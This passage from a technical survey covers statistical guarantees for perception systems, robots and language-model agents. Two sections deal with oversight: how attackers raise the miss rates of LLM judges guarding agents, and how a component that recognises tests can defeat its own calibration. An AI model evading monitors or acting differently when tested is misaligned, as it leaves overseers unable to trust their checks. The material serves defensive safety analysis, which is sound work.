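| 0.50 | 98.9% | 98 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 275 | 6% |
| 1.00 | 99.95% | 1,000 | 0% |

These distances describe a weak attacker. A distance of 0.25, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by about a sixth of one step on a 255-step brightness scale. Covering a white area of 10 by 10 pixels with black changes the image by a distance of 17.3, about 70 times as large. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes to the whole image, but not a sticker on an obstacle.

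Results from 2024 and 2025 conflict on whether verification or smoothing gives smaller sets, and neither comparison isolates the effect of the method. Jeary and colleagues found that verification gave smaller sets, but they compared it with the corrected version of Gendler's method. Zargarbashi and colleagues report smaller sets from smoothing at the same small distances, but they used a stronger network.

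Smoothing whole trips requires many more calibration trips when the target is strict. For the range estimator's budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and r/σ = 0.5, the formula requires calibration to a failure rate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, which takes about 71,000 failure-free trips. That protects against a total change of r over the trip. An attacker who can change each of the 200 frames by r can cause a total change √200 (about 14) times as large, which lowers the required failure rate to below 10⁻²⁵. Bounding each frame separately and adding the failure probabilities would still take about 26 million trips. The verifier avoids this problem because it finds the worst case for each frame before the engineers take the trip's maximum.

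*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026) applies conformal risk control to the robustness check itself. The standard check runs the network about 2,000 times to show that no permitted change alters its label for a given picture. The substitute takes one run and is calibrated so that on average it wrongly approves at most 5% of pictures. Choosing the label still took another 50 runs. On ImageNet at a distance of 0.14, the standard check approved 70% of pictures and the substitute 56%. The substitute needs fewer runs because it gives up the guarantee for each picture. By the group inequality, a 5% limit over all pictures allows up to 8.9% (5/56) of the approved ones to be wrong.

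All these methods also assume that the attacker doesn't choose which unaltered cases occur, for example by waiting for wet ground at dusk.

### Altered calibration data

Someone may tamper with the calibration set, for instance a supplier who wants a component to pass or a labeller who hides its failures. If the attacker can alter at most m scores, engineers can defend against this by setting q to the (k+m)th smallest score instead of the kth. At least k of the scores up to that position are unaltered, so the new q can't be lower than the one from clean data.

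This works well for loose targets. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, allowing for ten altered scores means using the 911th smallest score instead of the 901st. The range estimator's q is already the largest of 9,985 scores, so a single altered trip can invalidate it. To tolerate one altered trip, the engineers need 15,800 trips, the same number that would let them accept one failure if no trips were altered. To tolerate two altered trips, they need 21,000.

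Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, want to prevent an attacker from changing the prediction set for any input. They also account for attackers who insert or delete cases, which they say the earlier *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) does not. They divide the calibration data into separate parts, compute a prediction set from each, and keep the labels that enough of the sets contain. Each case is assigned to a part based on its content, so inserting or deleting one case affects only one part.

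With ten parts and α = 0.1, the rule keeps a label that appears in at least eight sets. An attacker has to corrupt three parts to remove a label that appears in all ten sets, but only one part to remove a label that appears in exactly eight. The method protects the training data in a similar way, by training separate networks on separate parts and using the networks' votes as the score.

Scholten and Günnemann state that the combined set keeps its 90% coverage on clean data, but the rule's binomial threshold is calculated as if the ten sets succeeded or failed independently, when in fact all ten are applied to the same new case. For ten parts of 99 cases each and scores without ties, coverage is about 89%. Engineers can correct this by calibrating each part slightly more strictly. Strict targets are a bigger obstacle, because each part needs enough cases for a finite bound. For the range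 estimator, ten parts would need at least 33,330 trips, before any allowance for an unlucky calibration draw.

### Sequences chosen by an opponent

An attacker may control the order and content of all the cases. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists a 2022 method by Osbert Bastani and colleagues among those whose guarantees hold in such sequential settings. The method is called multivalid because it meets its target within many groups at once.

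For every combination of group and threshold, the method keeps a tally of whether the bound has failed more or less often than α. Before each step, it chooses at random between neighbouring thresholds from a fixed list, with probabilities that keep all the tallies close to their targets whatever case comes next. In the long run, the miss rate is close to α within each group and among the steps that used each threshold. The method therefore can't alternate between infinite and empty sets, as adaptive conformal inference can, because infinite sets never miss and their miss rate would be zero instead of close to α.

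The guarantee still limits only how often misses occur. If the robot's target is a 1% miss rate over 10,000 frames, it allows 100 misses, and an attacker can concentrate them in the frames where an obstacle is close. The engineers can treat frames with an obstacle within 4 metres as a separate group with the same 1% target. If the group contains 500 frames, the target still allows five misses there. In the earlier example, five consecutive frames that overstated the distance by 2 metres were enough to cause a collision.

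No method can guarantee more against such an opponent, because an attacker who sees a finite bound before choosing the next case, and can produce a case with a larger error, can make the bound fail at that step. Like adaptive conformal inference, the method also relies on being given the true answers, so an attacker who can falsify those answers controls the threshold.

### Attacks on a judge over many steps

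A software agent may have a judge, a language model that reads each proposed action and blocks those that violate a policy. Ray considers an attacker who can change the text the judge sees, up to a fixed amount, without changing the action. The robustness margin η is the largest increase in the judge's miss rate that such an attacker can cause at any threshold.

Ray uses δ for the permitted probability of an unsafe run, not for the chance of an unlucky calibration set. Without an attacker, engineers can keep a run of H steps within δ by calibrating the judge to miss at most δ/H of violations at each step. The attack adds at most η per step, so by the union bound the probability of an unsafe run is at most

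min{1, δ + H·η}.

For δ = 0.05, H = 10 and η = 0.02, the bound is 0.05 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.25, five times the target. It is only slightly conservative. If every step is a violation, the steps are independent and the attacker achieves the full margin, then the judge misses each violation with probability 0.025 and 22% of runs are unsafe.

Stricter calibration cannot compensate for the attack when η exceeds δ/H. The target miss rate per step would have to be δ/H − η, so that the attack raises it to no more than δ/H. In the example, δ/H is 0.005 and the target would be −0.015, which no judge can meet. Even if the judge never missed a violation without an attacker, the bound for the whole run would be 0.20. When η is this large, engineers who know only η have to reduce it, shorten the runs, accept more risk or block every action.

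Ray found that small changes to the input text raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 0.2 to 0.6. With a margin of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after five steps. Ray measured these increases at one fixed threshold, and a stronger attack may exist, so they are only lower limits on the margin, but repairing the bound requires an upper limit.

Randomised smoothing can limit how much an attack raises the miss rate of a judge of images, and the limit depends on the judge's threshold. At r/σ = 0.5, the increase is at most 19.7 percentage points at any threshold, but it can be that large only when the miss rate without an attack is near 40%. A judge calibrated to miss about 0.1% of violations without an attack would miss at most 0.5% under attack, which meets a target of 0.5%. Recalibrating the judge can therefore restore the target, but showing this requires the limit at the judge's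 own threshold rather than the worst case over all thresholds.

Testing a judge on known attacks doesn't provide an upper limit either. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, select instructions for a judge so that, with high confidence, it misses no more than a chosen share of attacks. Their guarantee requires the attacks in testing and in use to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Attackers whose attempts fail will try something else, so blocking attacks changes the distribution on which the guarantee depends.

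### Components that respond to being tested

The component can undermine its own calibration if it behaves differently during tests than in use. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have made the estimate of road emissions more precise but no more accurate.

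A learned component can do the same without being programmed to, if its inputs differ between tests and real use. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rate of a judge that monitors another model. The bound requires the monitored model's weights, instructions and prompt distribution to stay the same between certification and deployment. Test prompts and real prompts may look alike to the engineers but differ in ways the model responds to.

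Suppose a component recognises 90% of tests and never fails when it does. Its failure rate in the tests is then a tenth of its rate in use. After 9,985 failure-free test trips, the engineers can conclude only that it fails on at most 0.3% of real trips, rather than the 0.03% they could claim if it recognised no tests. If it recognises every test, they can conclude nothing about its failure rate in use. They can't estimate the share it recognises from the failure counts, because a component that recognises every test and one that never fails produce the same results.

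A better approach is to calibrate on real use. The engineers record the component's inputs and outputs in deployment, then choose at random which cases to label. The component has already acted by then, so it can't treat the chosen cases differently. Meanwhile, something else has to keep the system safe, such as a person who can stop the robot. If the component can detect that person's presence, the recorded cases may again differ from later ones. Random sampling also can't reveal a change in behaviour that starts after the sampling ends, for instance on a particular date.

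## What has been shown in perception systems

Geng and colleagues compute a conformal bound on the errors a network makes when processing sensor readings, then use it to calculate a set of positions that a vehicle can't leave while the bound holds. The network's errors depend on where the vehicle is and how it is moving. For example, camera images blur at speed, and a laser scanner picks up stray reflections at certain angles. Geng and colleagues therefore compute a separate bound for each region of the state space (all combinations of position, speed and heading), so that the worst situations don't determine the margin everywhere.

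### Error bounds by region

The method has four steps.

1. Divide the state space into box-shaped regions and give each region i a share αᵢ of the total miscoverage level α. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, searches for a good division on runs set aside for this purpose. It prefers small bounds in places the vehicle visits often and early in the run, because early errors have more time to grow.
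2. Score each calibration run, in each region, by the largest error that occurred while the vehicle was there. Apply split conformal prediction to these scores at level αᵢ to get the region's bound.
3. Add the shares. By the union bound, a new run keeps within the bound of every region it visits with probability at least 1−α.
4. Start from all permitted initial states and compute every state the vehicle can enter in one step if the error stays within the local bound. Repeat for each later step. A verification tool called Verisig does this and returns a sequence of reachable sets.

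A new run then stays inside the reachable sets with probability at least 1−α. The calibration runs come from the same controller that the proof covers, so the method avoids feedback shift. The fourth step is slow because when a reachable set crosses the border between two regions, two bounds apply and the tool has to follow both branches.

### The mountain car

The first test used a simulated car in a valley. Its engine is too weak to climb the right-hand slope directly, so it must first back up the left-hand slope to gain momentum. One network estimates the car's position from a greyscale picture, and another chooses the thrust. Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate and 2,000 to test. The target coverage was 95% of runs.

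They compared their method with an earlier one that sets a separate bound for each time step. The table gives results for equal shares of α. The size is the total width of the reachable intervals over all 90 steps.

| Bounds | Total size | Verification time | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.072 | 100 hours | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
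| 5 regions | 5.141 | 131 hours | 94.7% |
| 6 regions | 4.933 | 159 hours | 94.7% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| By time step, best of four | 5.508 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller than the best time-based result, but the computation took about five times as long. Two or three regions gave worse results than the time-based method. Having the algorithm set unequal shares of α made almost no difference with seven regions.

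The researchers computed 12 results from the same pool of calibration runs, and the seven-region result is the smallest. Picking the smallest favours bounds that are low by luck. The 2,000 test runs were not used to make that choice, so they provide a fair check. About 96 of them broke a bound, so the miss rate is at most about 5.7% with 95% confidence, using the exact binomial limit.

The researchers trained the position network on sharp pictures and added blur to the pictures in all 4,000 runs. The calibration and test runs had the same kind of blur, so the distribution shift they describe was between training and calibration. The conformal guarantee doesn't require training and calibration data to be similar, and the experiment doesn't show how well the bound would hold if the blur changed after calibration.

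### The racing car

The second test simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner between walls. A network uses 21 laser distance measurements to estimate how far the car has strayed from its planned path, and a filter smooths the estimates. The controller then steers fully left or fully right. Of the 4,000 runs, 1,000 were used to choose regions, 1,000 to calibrate and 2,000 to test. Each run lasted 50 steps, or five seconds.

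Here the gain in size almost disappeared, with the best regional bounds covering 2.456 square metres and the best time-based bounds 2.469. But the regional bounds held on 97.5% of test runs, against 94.6% for the time-based bounds. They also guaranteed that the car stays at least 21 centimetres from the walls, about one centimetre more than the time-based bounds did. The regional bounds probably exceeded the 95% target because the union bound is conservative.

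The steering rule caused most of the computing work. Whenever the sign of the estimated error was uncertain, the tool had to follow both a left turn and a right turn, so the number of branches grew exponentially. Geng and colleagues kept the number within a limit by merging similar branches into a larger set. With a limit of 25 branches, verification took 49 hours and proved a clearance of 9 centimetres, and with a limit of 100 it took 109 hours and proved 21 centimetres. Raising the limit to 500 took 336 hours and did not increase the proven clearance, because the car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before most of the branches appear.

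### The taxiing airplane

The taxiing study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, from NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, works in the opposite direction, starting from the controller and deriving the assumption that the network must meet. The method remains practical in a much finer model than the one described earlier. With 101 position intervals instead of three, the controller and dynamics had 92,709 states, but the assumption had only 301 and took 82 seconds to compute.

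A monitor can enforce this assumption by aborting the run when the network's outputs violate it. A model checker confirmed that, in the model, the monitored airplane never leaves the taxiway or turns too far. This proof needs no calibration data and doesn't establish how often the network is right. The network's accuracy determines only how often the airplane has to abort. On a long taxi run an abort is almost certain, so the real airplane's safety depends on whether it can stop safely.

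A companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), estimates how often the airplane would fail without that monitor. Using the same 11,108 images, supplied by Boeing, the researchers counted how often the network gave each possible answer for each true position and heading. The network put the airplane in the right position interval for 62% of images and the right heading interval for 70%. The researchers then replaced the camera and network with the counted frequencies and used a model checker to calculate the probability that the airplane would leave the taxiway.

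The frequencies are estimates, so the researchers also computed confidence intervals for the final result. They could do this for only four steps before reaching a two-hour time limit. The calculation also treated any mistake that never occurred in the data as impossible. For example, none of the 398 images taken far to the left of the centre line led the network to place the airplane on the right. If the images are independent, this shows with 95% confidence only that the mistake happens in fewer than 0.75% of such images.

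The model also treats errors at successive steps as independent. The same assumption affects a check that the researchers added to reject doubtful images. The check rejects 17.9% of images, and the system aborts after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, this would happen about three times in 100 million attempts. It would happen far more often if all ten images showed the same patch of wet tarmac, because one rejection would make the next more likely.

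Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed that such averages can mask large differences between conditions. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. When the airplane was centred and pointed straight ahead in the dark, the network reported a turned heading more often than the correct one.

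They then calculated the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps for an airplane that starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time:

| Light during the two halves of the run | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure assumes that the airplane's lighting changes at random from one step to the next, which doesn't happen in real flight. It overestimates the danger tenfold by day and underestimates it by almost half at night.

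Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for runs of any length. They looked for a set of starting conditions under which each 20-step stretch fails with probability at most ε, and checked that an airplane that survives a stretch still meets those conditions. The probability of failure over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1−ε)ᵏ. This is the survival-conditional product rule applied to time instead of components. In bright light they could use ε = 0.01, which gives an upper bound of 9.6% for ten stretches. For any mixture of light and dark they used ε = 0.306, which raises that bound to 97%. They advise taking the figures "with a grain of salt" because the model is coarse. The figures also have no confidence limits.

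In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu accepts that the images may not represent real operation, but argues that a system should at least be safe in the average case. On that view, the analysis is useful mainly for rejecting designs. An estimated 55% failure rate in the dark is enough reason not to taxi at night, even if the true rate is 40%.

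### Verifying against a model of the camera

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tried to avoid sampling error by modelling the images. They trained a small network to generate the image a camera would capture from a given position under given conditions, such as lighting. A verifier can then check the controller against every image the network can generate within a stated range of conditions.

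They applied this to a car that brakes for an obstacle. With an existing image model for the greyscale version of the task, their procedure classified every starting region as verified or as containing a failure. The best earlier verifier had left 38% of regions unclassified. Nobody had verified the colour version before, and with their own image model for it, the procedure classified over 80% of regions.

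Such a proof covers rare lighting as firmly as common lighting, which a conformal bound can't do. But it is about pictures drawn by the image model, and Akinwande and colleagues say that it applies to the real system only as far as that model is faithful. They tested the model's fidelity on simulated pictures that were not used to train it, which measures the average difference but doesn't limit the worst one. The proof also doesn't cover anything missing from the model, such as dirt on the lens.

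### Shields that act on prediction sets

A shield is software that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs. It normally needs the true state as input. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) instead give the shield a conformal prediction set of possible states, and it permits an action only if that action is safe in every state in the set. For example, if the set includes "slightly left" and "centred", a robot may steer only in ways that are safe from both positions.

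The experiment used a small wheeled robot in a simulated version of the taxiing task, with 5,500 images, 825 of them for calibration. The target coverage was 95%, 99% or 99.5% per image. Higher coverage made failures rarer but produced larger sets of possible states, and the robot got stuck when no action was safe for every state in the set. At 95%, it completed more runs than a robot whose shield used only the network's single best guess. At the two higher levels, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than that robot, and part of the drop in failures came from stopping early.

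The researchers leave a guarantee for the complete system to future work. They took the calibration images from random positions on the taxiway, but the shield changes which positions the robot visits. Even if the positions matched, the union bound over 30 images would allow for at least one miss on up to 15% of runs at the 99.5% level and 30% at the 99% level. It would give no guarantee at the 95% level.

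A proven guarantee covers robots that have perfect perception and never get stuck. If the shield permits only actions whose estimated risk is at most λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1−λ)ⁿ. The strictest setting in the experiment was λ = 0.1, which gives a bound of 96% over 30 steps. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would require a λ of about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

### Planning around people who move

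A robot among pedestrians also has to allow for where they will be in a few seconds. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) summarises the usual method, which is to calibrate a conformal region around each predicted path and require the planner to stay outside it. Lars Lindemann, Matthew Cleaveland and co-authors introduced this method in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2023) and tested it on a simulated car at an intersection full of pedestrians. Their guarantee assumes that the car doesn't affect how the pedestrians walk, but real pedestrians stop or hurry when a car approaches, which is a feedback shift.

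*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Its safety filter, which overrides dangerous commands, has to infer a pedestrian's intentions as the encounter unfolds. A standard conformal test counts every wrong inference as a filter failure, so it approves only a very cautious filter. Treating inference errors and filter errors separately made it possible to certify a filter that intervened less often, again in simulation.

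*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* combines conformal bounds on a vehicle's predicted motion with a neural-network verifier. One of its results assumes that the bound holds with probability 1−α for every fixed starting state. No useful distribution-free method can guarantee this for continuous states, so an engineer who uses the result needs separate evidence for that assumption.

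*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* points out that a reachable set calibrated to contain 95% of future states can differ greatly from the full set of states the system can enter. The remaining 5% may include a swerve into the next lane. By contrast, as long as the error bounds hold, the sets that Geng and colleagues compute include every state the vehicle can reach.

### Objects, poses and runways

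Most studies of object detection bound errors only in the image. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) studies the first stage of a landing system, in which a detector draws a box around the runway. A second network then finds the runway's corners inside the box, and the system uses geometry to calculate the airplane's position from them. The box must contain the whole runway, because the position becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners.

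The method widens the predicted box by a conformal margin on each side. Each margin gets a quarter of the miscoverage level, so by the union bound all four hold simultaneously with at least the target probability. Detectors are usually judged by how much the predicted and true boxes overlap, but a box can overlap well and still cut off a corner, so the method requires complete enclosure as well as good overlap.

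This bound leaves three gaps for a landing system. It covers only runways that the detector found, so a missed runway needs its own error budget. It applies to single boxes, while a landing involves many pictures of the same runway. The wider boxes also change the second network's input, so engineers must calibrate that network on the widened crops.

In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues corrected the height and width of boxes around signals in images taken from the train driver's viewpoint. They call their dataset exploratory and the work a first step. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) added methods that limit an average loss.

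In *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (2023), Heng Yang and Marco Pavone bound the error in an object's estimated pose, meaning its position and orientation. They calibrate a circle or ellipse around each of several marked points on the object, then keep every pose that places all the points inside their regions. If every region contains its true point, the resulting set must contain the true pose, so the second step adds no failure probability. On photographs of cluttered objects, the sets contained the true pose at the promised rates, such as 90%. Such a set suits a system proof better than a bound on boxes does, because a controller needs a distance.

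No controller acts on the outputs in any of these image studies, unlike in the walking-robot experiment by Dixit and co-authors.

### Generalisation bounds in aviation

In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, which uses visual landing guidance as an example. A second report followed in 2021. The reports propose "learning assurance", in which the developer has to justify the data, the training and the network's performance on new cases. This replaces the conventional practice of tracing each line of software to a requirement, which can't be done for a network's weights.

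This last step includes generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a network performs on new data than on the data its developers used. In its 2021 guidance for machine learning, EASA asks applicants for quantifiable guarantees of this kind. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that analyses like theirs could help fill this gap in future certification.

Classical bounds are too loose for the purpose. With n training images and a network whose VC dimension is d, one standard bound limits the gap between true and training error to

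√((d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n).

For d = 1 million, a modest figure for an image network, reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 135 billion images, because the bound covers every network that training could have produced. If the developers freeze the network first and test it on fresh images, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin with about 15,000 independent images.

A margin of one point is far from an aviation target. For the lightest class of small airplane, regulators usually expect fewer than 10⁻⁶ catastrophic failures per flight hour, and for airliners fewer than 10⁻⁹. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If any bad picture could cause a catastrophe, the union bound would require a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per picture even for the small airplane, and showing this would take more than 100 billion independent pictures. The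 two reports set out an assurance method but did not show that a network achieves such a rate. A real design would have to filter errors over time, compare the camera with other instruments or rely on a pilot, and each needs its own argument about how errors coincide.

### Distance from operational targets

The table compares the studies that analysed a complete control loop. "In a model" means the researchers calculated the loop's behaviour from measured network errors or generated images.

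| Study | Target level | Independent cases | Loop closed | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, mountain car | 95% per 90-step run | 1,500 calibration runs, 2,000 test runs | Yes | Simulated |
| Geng and colleagues, racing car | 95% per 50-step run | 1,000 calibration runs, 2,000 test runs | Yes | Simulated |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues, failure estimate | None set | 11,108 images, assumed independent | In a model | Images from Boeing |
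| Watson and colleagues, taxiing | None set | The same images, split by light | In a model | Images from Boeing |
| Scarbro and colleagues | 95%, 99% and 99.5% per image | 825 calibration images, 825 test images | In a model | Simulated |
| Akinwande and colleagues, braking | Every condition in the image model | No statistical bound | In a model | Simulated |

The delivery robot's operator allowed one unsafe trip in 1,000. A 5% miss rate per run is 50 times that. The racing car's runs last five seconds each, so at the same rate the bound could fail on up to 36 runs in every hour of driving, which is 36 billion times the airliner target. Most of these failures would probably not cause crashes, since the car has 21 centimetres to spare, but the bound doesn't show how many would.

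A larger calibration set would close part of the gap. With nine regions and 1,000 calibration runs, the strictest total level that still gives finite bounds is 9/1,001, or about 0.9%, even if every run visits every region. To reach 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the researchers would need about 46,700 runs through every region, or 65 hours of driving, which is feasible even with a real car. Each region's bound would then be the largest error in 46,700 runs, instead of roughly the fifth largest in 1,000. If the rarest errors near the corner are much larger than the ones seen so far, the reachable set will touch the wall and the proof will fail, however much data the researchers collect.

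## What has been shown in language models and agents

The perception studies bound errors in metres or degrees, which a controller proof can use directly. Errors in text have no such unit. Differently worded answers can all be right, and a long answer can be partly right. Engineers therefore have to decide what counts as a failure before they can calibrate a language model, and that choice determines whether the rest of the system can use the bound.

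### Turning text into a bounded event

Victor Quach and colleagues, in *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), bound the probability that a set of answers contains no acceptable one. Their system draws answers from the model one at a time, drops poor ones and near-duplicates, and stops when the set looks good enough. They use Learn then Test to choose the thresholds for dropping and stopping. A radiologist can choose the right draft report from such a set, but an agent that has to act can't use it this way because nothing in the set marks the acceptable answer. If the model too often fails to produce any acceptable answer, no threshold passes the test.

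In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto delete doubtful claims from a model's answers. They split each answer into separate claims and give each claim a confidence score. The answer's nonconformity score is the highest confidence score of any false claim in it. If the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the conformal threshold q, the remaining claims are all true with probability at least 1−α. In tests on biographies, factual questions and mathematics, they reached guarantees of 80% to 90% and kept most of the text.

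An answer with every claim deleted counts as true, so the method can meet any target by returning nothing. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (2024), found that it often deleted too much, and that its guarantee held on average but not equally well across topics. They adapted the method for overlapping groups to this problem. Their version can also lower the guaranteed probability for a particular answer to keep more of its text.

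An answer can contain only true claims and still be unsafe. For example, a model might describe a medicine correctly and add a correct warning about mixing it with alcohol, but have low confidence in the warning. Deleting the warning makes the answer more dangerous, even though every remaining claim is true. A system that relies on deleting low-confidence claims therefore needs a separate requirement for what the answer must contain.

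Allen Ren and colleagues, in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), chose an event that fits a system proof better. A language model lists a robot's possible next actions and rates the probability that each is right. A conformal threshold on these ratings determines which actions to keep. The robot acts if only one action remains, and otherwise asks a person. For tasks with several steps, the researchers gave each calibration task one score, taken from the step at which the model rated the right action lowest. The bound therefore covers the whole task, like the delivery robot's bound on the largest error in a trip. The task succeeds at the guaranteed rate if the person always chooses correctly. Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fernández Fisac reported in 2024 that the robot could ask fewer unnecessary questions if the model first retrieved stored examples of similar decisions.

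Some later work on asking for help gives up the distribution-free guarantee. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system uses the most similar debates in its calibration data to compute a lower bound on the probability that the current answer is right. It acts on the answer if the bound is high enough, and passes the question to a person if the bound is still too low after the last round. Distribution-free methods cannot give a useful bound for each individual debate, so Wang and colleagues assume that similar debates have similar accuracy.

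The researchers set a budget for the probability of a wrong action and divide it into three parts. They allow 3% for an unlucky calibration sample and 2% for information lost when the system summarises a debate in two numbers. The rest is the error rate they accept when the system acts. On the datasets where the system acted often, it handled up to 84% of questions itself, and its wrong actions used 9% to 12% of the budget. Usage was low partly because the researchers had picked each dataset's budget to keep usage at or below 10% on held-out training data.

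The budgets are also loose. The system compares a debate with at most 512 earlier ones. Even if all 512 ended in the right answer, the allowance for sampling error would lower the limit to 92.4%, so the system can't act unless the budget is at least 12.6%. On one set of school science questions, only about 5% of debates ended in a wrong answer, so a system that always acted on the final answer would have met that budget without calibration.

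### How many answers a model must withhold

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Kotte derives a minimum rate at which it must decline. Let μ be the base risk, the average loss (on a scale from 0 to 1) if the model answers every question. Let α be the permitted average loss on the answers it releases, and p the share of questions it answers.

1. If the released answers meet the target, they contribute at most αp to the base risk.
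2. The withheld answers contribute at most 1−p, because no loss exceeds 1.
3. Together they make up the whole base risk, so μ ≤ αp + (1−p).

Rearranging gives the share of answers the model must withhold:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The largest model in Kotte's tests, with 72 billion parameters, had a base risk of 0.24 when it looked for names in news articles. To meet a target risk of 0.10, it must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, which is (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10). If every answer were either right or wrong, 240 of 1,000 would be wrong, and withholding 156 of those would leave 84 errors among 844 answers, just under 10%. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had a base risk of 0.42 and must withhold at least 35.6% to meet the same target.

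A better model lowers this minimum, but more calibration data does not. Kotte's six models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger current models would have a lower base risk.

A model can withhold the minimum share of answers only if its confidence score identifies wrong answers perfectly. At a target error rate of 0.001, that minimum is 23.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Out of 1,000 answers, it could release about 760 with less than one error among them, so the score would have to identify practically all 240 wrong answers. If the score were unrelated to correctness, 24% of the released answers would be wrong however many the model withheld, so it would have to withhold everything to meet the target.

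Kotte measured how often a score ranks a better output above a worse one, where 50% is no better than chance. Scores based on the model's own token probabilities ranked the better output higher about 50% to 60% of the time on names, trivia and exam questions. Scores based on how much the model's answers agreed when it was asked ten times did so 60% to 82% of the time, which is still far from what a strict target requires.

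Kotte tested 179 combinations of model, dataset and score at four strict targets from 5% to 20%, and 80 of the 716 resulting cases (11%) were certified. Of those 80 certificates, 72 came from the 88 cases in which the loss hardly varied from example to example, and 8 came from the other 628. Copying fields from a text into a fixed format was the only task with so little variation on average, and its base risk was 3.3%. On the other datasets, the base risk ranged from 33% to 80%. It was highest for questions typed into a search engine, where the grading accepted only exact matches and so probably counted some correct answers as errors because they were worded differently.

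Looser targets helped only somewhat. With a target of 40%, Kotte could certify 28% of the pairings for finding names, 19% for exam questions and 13% for factual questions. On fresh cases from the same datasets, only one of 409 certified combinations exceeded its target over five random splits.

### Judges that had to block everything

A judge that guards an agent can meet any limit on missed violations by blocking every action. Ray found that all 23 judges tested did this when calibrated to a 5% target. The test used 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while attackers try to redirect it. Of the instructions, 97 were ordinary requests and 35 were attackers' goals.

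Each judge scored every instruction for risk, and the gate blocks any instruction that scores at or above a threshold. Ray calibrated the threshold on violations only. With n violations, the threshold is the score at position (n+1)α, rounded down, counting from the lowest. A new violation scores below this threshold with probability at most α, by the rank argument.

Ray split the 35 violations into two halves, which left at most 18 for calibration. As with the 18 taxiway pictures, this is one case too few for a 5% target, because even a threshold set at the lowest calibration score would permit a miss rate of 1/19, or 5.3%. The target can then be met only by blocking everything. This would be true even with a perfect judge, because the rule depends only on the number of violations.

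Where thresholds existed, they still blocked many ordinary requests. At a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of ordinary requests. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations on average, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so this doesn't establish that it met the target. Ray also tested judges on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. At a 10% target, two commercial judges missed 3% and 5% of harmful tasks and blocked 38% and 44% of harmless ones. Having more violations removes the empty-threshold problem, but the judge must still distinguish violations from ordinary requests.

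Agents that take several actions need more data. If the limit on missed violations is 5% for a run of ten actions, the permitted miss rate is 0.5% per action, and setting a threshold requires at least 199 violations in the calibration data. To show with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold meets the 0.5% rate, the judge would have to catch 598 violations without a miss.

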